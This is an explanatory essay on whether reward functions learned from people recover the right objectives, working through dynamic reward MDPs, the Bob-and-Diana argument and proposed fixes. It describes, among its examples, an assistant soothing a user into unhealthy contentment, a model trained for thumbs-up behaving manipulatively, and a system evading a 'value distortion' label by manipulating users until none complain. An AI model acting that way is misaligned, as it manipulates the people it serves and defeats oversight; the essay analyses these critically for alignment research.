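# Whether reward functions learned from people can recover the right objectives when the environment is incompletely specified

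## What does it mean to learn a reward function from people?

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down in full. Designers gather people's actions, choices between two options, ratings or statements as evidence of what those people want. They use this evidence to fit a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each step a system can take, and then train the system to make the total as large as possible. Developers of the leading chatbots use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

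For some tasks, designers can write down the reward function directly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for any other fully specifies what the player wants. An assistant that answers letters or orders dinner has no such simple rule, and it can face far too many situations for anyone to assign each one a reward by hand. Designers therefore infer the reward function from people. The inferred function may not match what the system ought to do, and this is hardest to check when the formal description of the situation omits something relevant.

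*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard her earlier instructions and order fast food. A reward function learned from Alice when she made the first request would presumably score refusing the order highly, while one learned when she made the second would score placing it highly, and neither determines which request the assistant should follow.

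The same paper also gives a less comfortable version of the example. Suppose the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health raised satisfaction more than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then soothes her, and Alice eats badly but is sincerely content. She endorses the outcome at the end, though she might have found it horrifying at the beginning.

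### States, actions and a total to maximise

Designers usually describe a task to a learning algorithm as a Markov decision process (MDP), written $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be included in the state.

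Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as his smallest example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature lies within 2° of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for instance "heat whenever the room is below 70". Suppose the room starts at 65° and moves 2° per step, up with the heater on and down with it off. That policy takes the room through 67, 69, 71, 69 and 71. Score each step by the temperature it ends on, and five steps earn 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A policy of never heating earns 0. Since transitions can be random, the general aim is the highest expected total over the $H$ steps of the task:

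$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here the designer wrote $R$ by hand. In reward learning, $R$ is the missing piece.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

One way to learn a reward function is to watch somebody who already does the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of that person's states and actions and searches for a reward function under which the behaviour would have been sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which set out the problem and found the approach attractive because a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in every state. A reward function can also guide a system in situations nobody has demonstrated, such as when a self-driving car is on a street it has never driven.

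*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inferring a reward function from behavior an ill-posed problem because several reward functions can make the same policy the best one. In the thermostat example, a person who works the heater by hand and produces the temperatures 67, 69, 71, 69, 71 might want the room within 2° of the target or within 1°, and both rewards fit the record perfectly. Real demonstrations are also noisy, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the features a designer chooses to measure inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

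The other main route, and the standard one for language models, is to show people two outputs and ask which they prefer. The learner then needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

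Suppose that in Alice's first week the reward is 2 for "decline and suggest a salad" and 0 for "place the order". The model predicts that she picks the salad reply with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, about 0.88. Training works in the other direction, inferring rewards from choices. If Alice picked the salad reply in 88 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards would be close to 2. With many different pairs, an algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For longer stretches of behaviour, Van Roy describes the common practice of adding up the rewards along each stretch and putting the two sums into the same formula.

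Adding 50 to both of Alice's rewards leaves the prediction at 0.88. As Lambert points out, only differences in reward matter in this model, so comparisons can determine the gap between two replies but not the zero point. This is harmless when a single learner ranks replies to a single person, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to compare Alice's rewards with another person's, or with her own from a different month.

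### What the description contains and what it can omit

The specification of an environment is its formal description, which includes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and, where the designer models them, the person's possible mental states. Every specification leaves something out. The thermostat's state is only a temperature, so it doesn't include the price of electricity or whether a baby is asleep in the room. Two evenings that differ only in whether the baby is there are represented by the same states.

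Van Roy explains why this goes beyond careless modelling. A system receives only observations and has to build its state from them by some update rule. The person giving feedback also keeps track of the situation, perhaps by a different rule, and approves or disapproves of the situation as *they* see it. A learner would therefore have to work out both what the person values and which states the person has in mind while valuing it. In Alice's case, the assistant's state might include her past orders and her earlier instruction, but it could easily leave out whether she dropped the diet after a talk with her doctor or because the assistant kept telling her not to worry. Most people would want to know that before deciding what the assistant should do.

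The standard RLHF set-up for chatbots has a particularly large omission: it does not represent how a reply affects the person who reads it. As Lambert describes it, the state is a prompt drawn from a dataset, the action is the whole reply, and the episode ends there, so the reply does not determine the next prompt. Designers can model several turns of conversation as a longer task, but that departs from the standard form.

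### Three things that go by the name of "what Alice wants"

People discussing reward learning can easily confuse three things. The *learned reward* is the function the algorithm produces by fitting a finite amount of feedback under an assumption such as Bradley-Terry. The *present evaluation* is the function that would exactly fit every judgement the person would make now, including those nobody has asked for. The *normative objective* is what the system ought to pursue for the people it serves, all things considered, whether or not anyone has stated it.

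The learned reward can differ from the present evaluation even when people know what they want. Van Roy recounts a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and the experimenters fitted a reward function to their choices and trained a policy on it. The policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there, which nobody who compared the clips wanted. Van Roy's explanation is that people's choices partly reflect what they expect to come next, so the fitted reward function assigned the ladder the value of what lay beyond it. Better data or a better model of choice can shrink this kind of gap, and Van Roy describes a choice model designed to do so.

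The gap between the present evaluation and the normative objective is of a different kind. Suppose we knew everything Alice would say tonight about every possible reply. We would know that she wants the burger and wants the assistant to forget the diet. But her instruction from the first week and her reasons for giving it would remain, and we could not determine how much they count from more data about tonight.

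### When the person's evaluations can change

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so it can't represent a person whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), written $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$, where $\Theta$ is a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

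Each $R_\theta$ assigns a reward to every step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. This reflects the fact that people have views now about what others should do to them later, when they may feel differently. Alice's first instruction is one such view.

Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of $R_\theta$ when the system follows policy $\pi$. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $V_\theta$. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach:

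$$\bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \arg\max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi) = \varnothing$$

In words, each cognitive state has its own set of best policies, and no policy belongs to all of those sets.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant chooses at each of ten steps between encouraging Alice's diet and soothing her worries. Alice starts out careful and rates encouragement 1 and soothing −5. One round of soothing makes her contented, and she then rates encouragement −1 and soothing 3. Careful Alice would score ten rounds of encouragement at 10 and ten rounds of soothing at −50, while contented Alice would score them at −10 and 30. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous. If the designers train the assistant on whatever Alice reports at each moment, soothing scores −5 in the first round and 27 over the next nine. Its total of 22 beats the 10 available from encouragement,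 so the assistant does what its designers asked for by soothing her into contentment.

An ordinary MDP is the special case with a single $\theta$, so it can never be ambiguous in this sense. Most training methods still assume a single $\theta$. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that designers make this assumption when they pick a set of values or preferences and hold it fixed, or when they build a personalised assistant that targets the user's currently inferred preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) interprets the DR-MDP as exposing a normative problem beneath the technical one, because once a model includes preference change, the right behaviour is underdetermined until somebody decides which of the changing preferences should count.

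### Whose numbers are they?

Carroll and colleagues use an unusual definition of a person's reward function, $R_\theta$. They define it as whatever a state-of-the-art reward learning method would output if used to learn how the person, in their current cognitive state, would evaluate every possible step, rather than as what the person really values. If the method were used on the same person twice, eighty years apart, the two outputs would almost certainly differ. In that sense people's reward functions change, whether or not their deeper values do.

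Under this definition, whatever the method fails to separate from the reward counts as part of it. Existing methods include hunger, passing moods, mistaken beliefs and lack of skill, so a learner may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on clickbait prefer it. The paper calls it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only their beliefs have, or when they decline breakfast because they have just eaten, but what counts as reward still depends on the best available method. Some of the conflict between careful and contented Alice could therefore be an artefact of the method, and a better method might remove part of it.

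Defining a reward function as the output of a learning method is defensible, because that output is the only reward function a designer ever has. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's one "true" reward function, if such a thing exists, will ever be accessible. But the definition limits what they can show. They contend that two situations can match in every state, action, transition and reward and still call for opposite behaviour, but the rewards that match are *learned* rewards. Someone who believes in true preferences could accept the whole argument and blame the learning methods. Carroll and colleagues also assume throughout that the designer already knows all of these reward functions and how they change, and they find that the ambiguity remains. That makes it hard to attribute the ambiguity to a lack of data about what each self would say.

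Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that anything relevant to the choice belongs in the description, so a description without it was defective from the start. Their answer is largely practical. First, the feedback people give, and the rewards fitted to it, may not capture everything that bears on what the system should do. Second, nothing guarantees that contented Alice's 3 and careful Alice's −5 are in the same units, or that either shares a scale with another person's numbers. Third, even where people could in principle supply what is missing, somebody has to ask them, and Van Roy warns that in complex environments, learning from choices between long stretches of behaviour may require too much human effort.

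## Can two situations with the same formal description call for opposite behaviour?

Carroll and colleagues argue that two situations with the same formal description can call for opposite behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge a woman named Diana off the couch to exercise. The two examples have the same formal description, including the rewards, but intuition favours leaving Bob alone and, at least to some extent, nudging Diana. If both intuitions are right, no rule based only on the formal description can handle both cases correctly.

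### Bob and Diana

Bob has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state he doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, and in his influenced state he does. He starts in his natural state. Nothing in the outside world changes, so the description needs only one external state. At each step the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which leaves him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state, whichever state he was in before.

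Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he has come to believe them, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even when he has stopped believing them.

Diana starts out tired, scrolling through bad news on the couch. If the trainer nudges her, she works out and becomes energised. If it does nothing, she stays tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired, although she knows she won't welcome them then.

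The rewards are the same in both cases:

| Who is evaluating the step | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self (natural Bob, tired Diana) | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced self (conspiracist Bob, energised Diana) | −100 | 100 |

As with Alice, each self scores every step, including those on which the other self is present.

We can turn Bob's description into Diana's just by changing the names. "Natural" becomes "tired", "influenced" becomes "energised", and "show conspiracy theories" becomes "nudge". Both descriptions have one external state, two cognitive states, two actions and the same starting point. Once the names are changed, each action leads to the same cognitive state in both descriptions, and all four rewards match.

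Both cases are also normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best for both selves. Suppose the system acts for $H$ steps and influences the person on $k$ of them. The two selves would score the whole run as follows:

$$V_{\text{initial}} = 10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

$$V_{\text{influenced}} = -100(H-k) + 100k = 200k - 100H$$

Each additional act of influence lowers the total reward according to the initial self and raises it according to the influenced self. Over ten steps, doing nothing throughout earns 100 from the initial self and −1,000 from the influenced self, while influencing at every step earns −1,000 from the initial self and 1,000 from the influenced self. The only best policy is therefore never to influence according to the initial self, and always to influence according to the influenced self.

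### Claim 1

Carroll and colleagues conclude (Claim 1) that even if a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP has exactly one correct way to behave, its mathematical structure may not be enough to identify that behaviour.

They assume "for the sake of argument" that the evaluations of natural Bob and energised Diana are the ones that should count. The system should then never influence Bob and always nudge Diana. A general objective is a formula that scores each possible course of events using only the formal description. Bob's case and Diana's have the same formal description, so any such formula ranks the same policies highest in both, and a system that follows it will either leave Diana on the couch or turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

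To make this more vivid, Carroll and colleagues imagine a single DR-MDP that starts at random in one of the two situations. They acknowledge that this would require extending their formalism, which has a fixed starting point and contains only the cognitive states a person can reach. If the merged version has one state called "Bob's living room" and another called "Diana's living room", a designer could get both cases right by writing an objective that treats the two names differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers can easily tailor objectives to examples this simple, so their claim concerns general rules, which would give the same answers if somebody renamed the states and actions.

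General rules matter because designers can't write a separate clause for every situation. On a social media platform, whatever the system shows will influence the user somehow. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system should steer people towards or away from particular hobbies, travel interests or political parties, or should try not to steer them at all. A single objective would have to produce acceptable behaviour in all of these cases and in others its designers never thought of.

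### When one rule can be right everywhere

The reasoning about Bob and Diana is an instance of a more general result. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper about collaboration between AI agents, proves it for any system that sees only part of its situation. Let $x$ be a situation, $\Omega(x)$ its description, and $C(x)$ the set of behaviours that would be acceptable in it. A rule assigns one behaviour to each description. A rule that is acceptable in every situation exists if and only if, for every description $y$ that occurs,

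$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \varnothing$$

In words, all the situations that share a description must also share at least one acceptable behaviour.

To prove this, suppose a rule is acceptable in every situation. It assigns a single behaviour to each description $y$, so that behaviour must be acceptable in every situation $y$ describes. Conversely, if the situations behind each description share an acceptable behaviour, we can build such a rule by picking one shared behaviour for each description.

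Under the premise of Claim 1, the only acceptable policy for Bob is never to influence and the only acceptable policy for Diana is always to nudge, so no rule works for both.

The theorem's impossibility result doesn't apply to two situations with the same description if one behaviour is acceptable in both, even when they differ in important ways. *Global Coherence* notes that a cautious action removes the impossibility if it is valid in every situation that looks the same. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with a limited view of the world, which can act well without knowing which state they are in as long as the uncertainty doesn't force a choice between conflicting actions. A rule therefore needs to distinguish Bob from Diana only if leaving Diana alone is wrong.

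### How often a rule must go wrong

Suppose a system meets many people whose cases all have this description. A share $p$ of them are like Bob, and the remaining $1-p$ are like Diana. A deterministic rule has to treat them all the same way. If it leaves everyone alone, it errs on the Diana-like cases, a share of $1-p$. If it influences everyone, it errs on the Bob-like cases, a share of $p$. The lowest error rate it can achieve is therefore

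$$\min(p,\; 1-p)$$

If 70% of cases are Bob-like, the better rule is to leave everyone alone, which is wrong 30% of the time. With an even split, either rule is wrong half the time. Choosing between the rules at random doesn't help, because the expected error rate is then a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

Counting errors treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* gives a version that weights mistakes by their severity. If two indistinguishable states have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and acting wrongly in them causes losses $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the lowest achievable expected loss is $\min\{p_1\Delta_1,\; p_2\Delta_2\}$. Suppose that turning a Bob into a conspiracy theorist is ten times as bad as leaving a Diana on the couch, and one case in five is Bob-like. Influencing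 everyone gives an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per case, and leaving everyone alone gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Doing nothing is therefore the better rule, although it is wrong in 80% of cases.

A designer can sensibly choose a rule this way, but has to get $p$ and the costs from somewhere other than the description. The learned rewards can't supply the costs, since those rewards are the same for Bob and Diana. If the costs are uncertain, or people disagree about them, the designer has to settle that too before the formula is useful.

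### What the argument proves and what it assumes

Part of this argument is simple logic and doesn't depend on a theory of what is good for people. Bob's and Diana's descriptions match, so a rule whose only input is the description must give the same output for both. If no output is acceptable in both cases, the rule fails in at least one of them, and the bound on its error rate follows.

The argument also needs three assumptions. The first is that these situations have right answers. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no unambiguously correct way to combine the evaluations of a person's different selves, which is why Claim 1 begins with "even if". But denying that there are right answers doesn't defend reward learning, because there would then be no correct objective for a learned reward to recover.

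The second assumption is that it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues support it only by appeal to intuition. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture on theories of equality, Sen (1979) calls this way of arguing a "case-implication critique". Such a critique applies a general principle to a stark case and compares the result with our intuitions, rather than testing the principle against a more fundamental one. It can be powerful, but someone confident enough in the principle can keep it and give up the intuition.

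Some people defend the objective from the example of soothing Alice, which adds up the rewards a person reports at each moment. Over three steps, influencing Bob then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. A defender would conclude that, if the numbers are correct, the system ought to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's and Diana's cases would then call for the same behaviour, and the argument would fail. Carroll and colleagues reply that the defender has to assume that rewards at different times can be added up and that the rewards of different selves are comparable, and that philosophers and economists contest both assumptions.

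Sen calls a related position "welfarism", the view that we can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely from the utilities in it. Similarly, a rule based only on rewards can take account of how strongly Bob objects to conspiracy theories, but not of the fact that they are false, unless their falsehood affects his rewards. Someone who thinks that falsehood matters in itself has a reason to reject such a rule even before considering Diana.

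The third assumption is that reward learning would return the same numbers in both cases. Carroll and colleagues did not measure these numbers. They chose values they thought a learning process could plausibly produce, for example by asking people in each cognitive state to rate every possible step. In Bob's case, they reason that someone with a very low opinion of conspiracy theorists might well insist that the system never show him conspiracy material, perhaps especially if he were to become a conspiracy theorist himself.

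It is harder to believe that Diana, however tired, would rate an unwanted nudge as low as Bob rates the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist. If both used the same scale, we might expect her to give it something like −5 instead of −100. But their numbers may be in different units, and changing hers would not fully solve the problem. With −5, tired Diana would still rank policies by how rarely they nudge her, just as natural Bob ranks them by how rarely they influence him. A rule that used only each self's ranking of policies would therefore still treat the two cases alike. To separate them, a rule would have to use the sizes of the numbers, and we would need some reason to trust those sizes.

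### Is the example too small to matter?

Carroll and colleagues argue that their examples, though simple, are enough to prove that failures exist. This is their answer to the reasonable doubt that anything important follows from a table of four numbers, when real people have more than two cognitive states and real assistants have more than two actions. The answer is right as far as Claim 1 goes, because a single pair of cases, however small, refutes the proposal that a general rule can always find the correct behaviour from the formal structure.

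But we can't tell from the pair how common such cases are. The bound $\min(p, 1-p)$ applies only within a group of situations that share a description, and the argument doesn't establish how large these groups are in practice. Exact matches should become rarer as descriptions grow richer, because two situations can then differ in more ways. Carroll and colleagues think it quite plausible that learning would produce the same or very similar rewards in cases that call for opposite behaviour, but they give no data, and they call work with real people an important next step.

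The rewards need only be very similar, not identical, for this problem to arise. Suppose Bob's rewards came out as 10 and −100 and Diana's as 11 and −98. A rule could in principle tell them apart, but to get both cases right it would have to reverse its advice over a difference of one or two points. That difference probably reflects noise in the feedback and has nothing to do with why we would treat Bob and Diana differently. The next person like Bob might have Diana's numbers, and the rule would then give the wrong advice.

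There is some evidence that harmful influence like that in Bob's case can arise outside toy examples. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described experiments in which researchers took a safety-trained language model and trained it further to earn a thumbs-up from users. The reward went up, but in rare cases the model behaved manipulatively. One of his examples involves a user called Pedro, whose meth addiction is recorded in the system's memory. The experiments are much weaker evidence for Claim 1 than for the existence of harmful influence, because Claim 1 would require a second user with the same learned rewards for whom the same influence would have been right.

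### Is it paternalistic to nudge Diana?

Many readers will be less sure about Diana than about Bob. Nudging her could be justified on the grounds that her energised self is in some sense her "higher self", whose judgement she would endorse on reflection. But she is an adult who has made it plain that she wants to be left alone, and Carroll and colleagues themselves ask whether the system should respect her autonomy.

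Their own assessment of the two cases strengthens the objection. In an appendix, they give rough marks to the policies that different objectives would recommend. They mark leaving Bob alone as desirable, leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable, and nudging Diana as hard to assess. They add that readers may disagree. But if we take the marks at face value, a rule of never influencing anyone is acceptable in both cases, and the condition proved in *Global Coherence* is satisfied. The example shows an impossibility only if we make the stronger assumption that leaving Diana alone is wrong.

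The argument needs a case in which the system is *obliged* to influence someone who doesn't want it. *Constructive Alignment* lists examples of changing people's preferences that society often approves of, including moral education and public health campaigns against smoking, but these suggest only that influence is sometimes legitimate. If the trainer is merely *allowed* to nudge Diana, it is also allowed not to, so doing nothing is still acceptable in both situations.

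Diana's table could also describe a support chatbot talking to a man with a treatable addiction. While he is using, he gives −100 to any message that encourages treatment and 10 to silence on the subject. Such messages would bring him into recovery, where he gives 100 to the messages and −100 to silence, even for times when he is using. If the chatbot falls silent, he relapses. Many people who would leave Diana in peace would think it wrong for the chatbot never to mention treatment.

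Someone could still object that a person's present refusal should always be respected. This position is coherent and gives a general rule, which is to follow the initial self. But it is much stronger than the claim that Diana should be free to stay on her couch, because it has to hold for every situation with this description. It also conflicts with a distinction that *Constructive Alignment* reports from bioethics, between autonomous preferences and those that result from coercion or illness. If this distinction matters to what the chatbot should do, we need to know which kind of preference the man has, and the four rewards don't include that information.

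The argument doesn't require certainty about the verdicts either. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result about memory, that an agent which treats two histories as the same when the right bets after them clearly differ must make errors on at least one of them. We can apply similar reasoning to moral judgements. Suppose you are 90% confident that the system should leave Bob alone and 60% confident that it should nudge Diana. Leaving both alone gives an expected 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 mistakes, and influencing both gives 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which no rule based only on their shared description can achieve. The advantage disappears if your confidence about Diana drops to 50%, so for readers who find the nudge plainly paternalistic, the argument needs the addiction case or something like it.

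### The missing facts

Carroll and colleagues concede that their result partly depends on the description being incomplete. Their description of Bob and Diana leaves out a great deal, including whether the material shown to Bob is true and whether Diana signed up for a personal trainer because she knew she would end up on the couch.

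## Would a fuller description of the situation settle what is right?

An obvious reply to Claim 1 is that the designer should add these missing facts to the description, so that the two cases no longer match.

There is a strong argument for this reply. Suppose a friend tells you that it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to nudge her neighbour, although the two women and their situations are exactly alike. You would ask what the difference was, and "there isn't one" wouldn't be an acceptable answer. Your question assumes that two situations cannot differ in what is right unless they also differ in some other fact. Philosophers call this principle *supervenience*, and most of them accept it, whatever else they disagree about. If it is true, a description that contained every fact would distinguish any two situations that call for opposite behaviour, so some rule for choosing behaviour from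 such descriptions would be right in every situation.

Even if a designer overcame the practical obstacles that Carroll and colleagues point to and recorded every relevant fact, the designer would still have to find the correct rule, because supervenience implies only that one exists. Suppose a description consists of ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the material is true and whether the person asked for it. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible descriptions. A rule assigns "influence" or "leave alone" to each of them, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. If the ten facts are enough, at least one of those rules is right. Judging a single case rules out half of the rules but leaves the other 1,023 descriptions undecided, and adding an eleventh fact would double the number of descriptions to 2,048. To go further, we have to assume that some cases are alike in the respects that matter,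 and deciding which respects matter is most of the moral question.

The designer needs a variable that separates cases for the right reason, and a rule for using it. It is easy to find a variable that merely tells two cases apart. If Diana's couch is green and Bob's is brown, couch colour distinguishes them. A rule of nudging only people on green couches then gets both cases right, but it is useless for the next person.

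### Putting the person's state of mind into the state

One proposal is to merge two things the model already contains, the cognitive state $\theta$ and the ordinary state $s$, into an augmented state $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$ and use a single reward function $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$. Bob would then have one fixed reward function that depends on his state of mind, much as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. The result is an ordinary MDP, and the conflict between his two selves seems to disappear.

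The problem returns when we fill in the numbers. On the step when the system first shows Bob conspiracy theories, he starts out natural and ends up influenced. Natural Bob rates that step −100 and Influenced Bob rates it 100, but the merged model allows only one rating. If the designer uses the rating of Bob as he is at the start of the step, influencing him throughout again scores highest in any task of three steps or more. If the designer uses the average of the two ratings, which is 0, it scores highest in any task of two steps or more. If the designer uses the rating of Bob as he is at the end of the step, it scores highest even in a one-step task. Even with a penalty of −10,000 on that first step, influencing him scores highest once the task lasts 113 steps, because every later step still earns 100. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so whatever the designer enters for him applies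 equally to her.

Carroll and colleagues think we can interpret the merged model in two ways. First, it could require us to use the person's rating as they are at the start of each step. An assistant with this objective soothes Alice into contentment. Adopting the objective is a substantive moral choice, although the notation makes it look automatic. It also ignores the person's state at the end of the step for no stated reason. Second, the merged model could leave open whose rating counts, and then the designer is no better off than before.

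The designer may even be worse off, because the merged model cannot record some of the ratings that matter. Natural Bob rates a future in which he contentedly watches conspiracy videos at −100. But the merged model has only one entry for that step, and under the first interpretation it holds contented Bob's rating of 100. Only someone who isn't currently being happily manipulated can object to such manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues think that judgements like natural Bob's may be quite important.

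### Putting the whole history into the state

A still fuller description would include everything that has happened so far. Suppose an objective gives a score $U(\xi)$ to each complete course of events $\xi$, which includes every state, cognitive state and action. Carroll and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for any such $U$ we can build an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function and exactly the same best policies.

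The construction is short. Each new state is the full record up to that point:

$$\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, \theta_t)$$

Each transition adds the latest action, state and cognitive state to the record. The reward is 0 on every step except the last, when it is $U(\xi)$ for the complete record. The total reward for any course of events is therefore $U(\xi)$, so a policy that is best for one problem is best for the other.

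If the system acts on Bob for only two steps, four histories are possible. Here is how three different objectives would score them:

| First step, second step | Initial self scores both steps | Self at the start of each step scores it | Final self scores both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing, influence | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Influence, nothing | −90 | −200 | −90 |
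| Influence, influence | −200 | 0 | 200 |

The designer can use any of the three columns as the final rewards. Over two steps, the best policy is to leave Bob alone under the first two columns and to influence him twice under the third. Theorem 2 holds for all three, and would hold for four numbers picked at random. It does support reward functions in one respect, because it shows that if there is a correct way to score whole histories, a fixed reward function can express it. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't help anyone decide what $U$ should be.

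Including the history can still help separate cases. If the record goes back to the day Diana signed up for her trainer, it will differ from Bob's, and an objective can treat the two differently. But the history contains only facts that were in the states, so if the states never include whether the videos are true, even a complete record won't include it. A longer record also gives the designer more to score. With two actions per step, there are $2^H$ possible action sequences over $H$ steps, which is more than a billion for 30 steps. Nobody can score them one at a time, so the designer needs a general principle about which parts of the past matter and how.

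### Adding facts about how the change came about

The most promising principle is to judge a change in a person by how it came about. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that people's values do change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. On her view, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that always served the person's initial self could fail the second requirement by working against a change of mind that the person had reached freely.

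Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise distinguish permissible preference change from outright manipulation. They also stress *meta-preferences* (preferences about which preferences to have, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes) and preferences about how one's preferences change.

The DR-MDP cannot express these directly. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, so they can reward or penalise a change in the person only through the actions that cause it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each reward function score the change itself. Tired Diana could then give −5 to the nudge and 50 to becoming energised, while natural Bob could give −100 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Their numbers would no longer match, and the difference would be related to why we want to treat them differently.

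The simplest version is a variable $c$ that equals 1 if the person asked beforehand for this kind of influence. If Diana signed up for her trainer, her $c$ is 1 and Bob's is 0. The rule "influence if and only if $c = 1$" then gets both cases right.

Suppose a third person, Erik, is dangerously underweight and has signed up for an app that urges him to skip meals. When he is hungry, he gives −100 to being urged and 10 to being left alone. Being urged exhilarates him, and in that state he gives 100 to being urged and −100 to being left alone, even for times when he is hungry. If the app does nothing, the exhilaration passes. Erik's case has the same structure, four rewards and $c$ as Diana's, yet most people would want the app to leave him alone. A $c$ of 0 doesn't settle what is right either. The man with the treatable addiction never asked anyone to talk him into treatment, so his $c$ is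 0, like Bob's, but many people would still think it wrong for his chatbot to stay silent.

We could add a second variable for whether the influence damages the person's health, which would separate Erik from Diana. But if conspiracy theories don't damage Bob's health, he still has the same values for both variables as the man with the addiction. We would need a third variable, perhaps for whether the person's present refusal comes from an illness.

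Nothing shows that this goes on forever. If supervenience is true, it must end somewhere, and a short list of variables may be enough for nearly every case a personal trainer meets. But in each of these examples we judged the case first and then looked for a fact that would support the judgement. We supplied the view that illness matters more than a request made in advance, which was not in the description.

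Other proposed variables have similar problems. The formal description already includes reversibility, which seems relevant because it is worse to push someone into a state they can't leave. But reversibility is the same for Bob and Diana, because each returns to their initial self as soon as the system does nothing. Real conspiracy theorists presumably don't recover so quickly, so a designer who modelled Bob's transitions more accurately could use reversibility to distinguish him from Diana, but not from someone whom the system had permanently cured of a phobia.

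A variable for false beliefs does better. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring every step as the person would score it if their beliefs were correct. If conspiracist Bob enjoys the videos only because he thinks they are true, his 100 would drop sharply. But a system could show an anxious man only accurate reports of violent crime until he wants to see nothing else. Each report is true, so the variable has the same value as in Diana's case, but few people would defend what the system did. The man might end up with a false belief about how common crime is, but the system could also show him the correct statistics, and he could read them and keep watching.

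### Finding out whether a change was legitimate

We could try to avoid the growing list by using a single variable for legitimacy. A natural definition is how far the person steered the change and could have slowed or stopped it. Somebody then has to determine its value in real cases, and two recent papers give an idea of how hard that is.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI chatbots can disempower their users, includes instructions for labelling real conversations. The instructions distinguish "value distortion" from legitimate value development, and the signs of distortion include a user who later describes feeling talked into a moral position or who resents having deferred to the AI. The user must also connect the regret to the AI's influence. If that link is missing or unclear, the label is "Unknown" or "No". This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it detects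 distortion mainly when users later complain. Conspiracist Bob doesn't complain, and neither does Alice once the assistant has soothed her. A system trained to avoid this label could do so by influencing users so completely that none of them regretted it.

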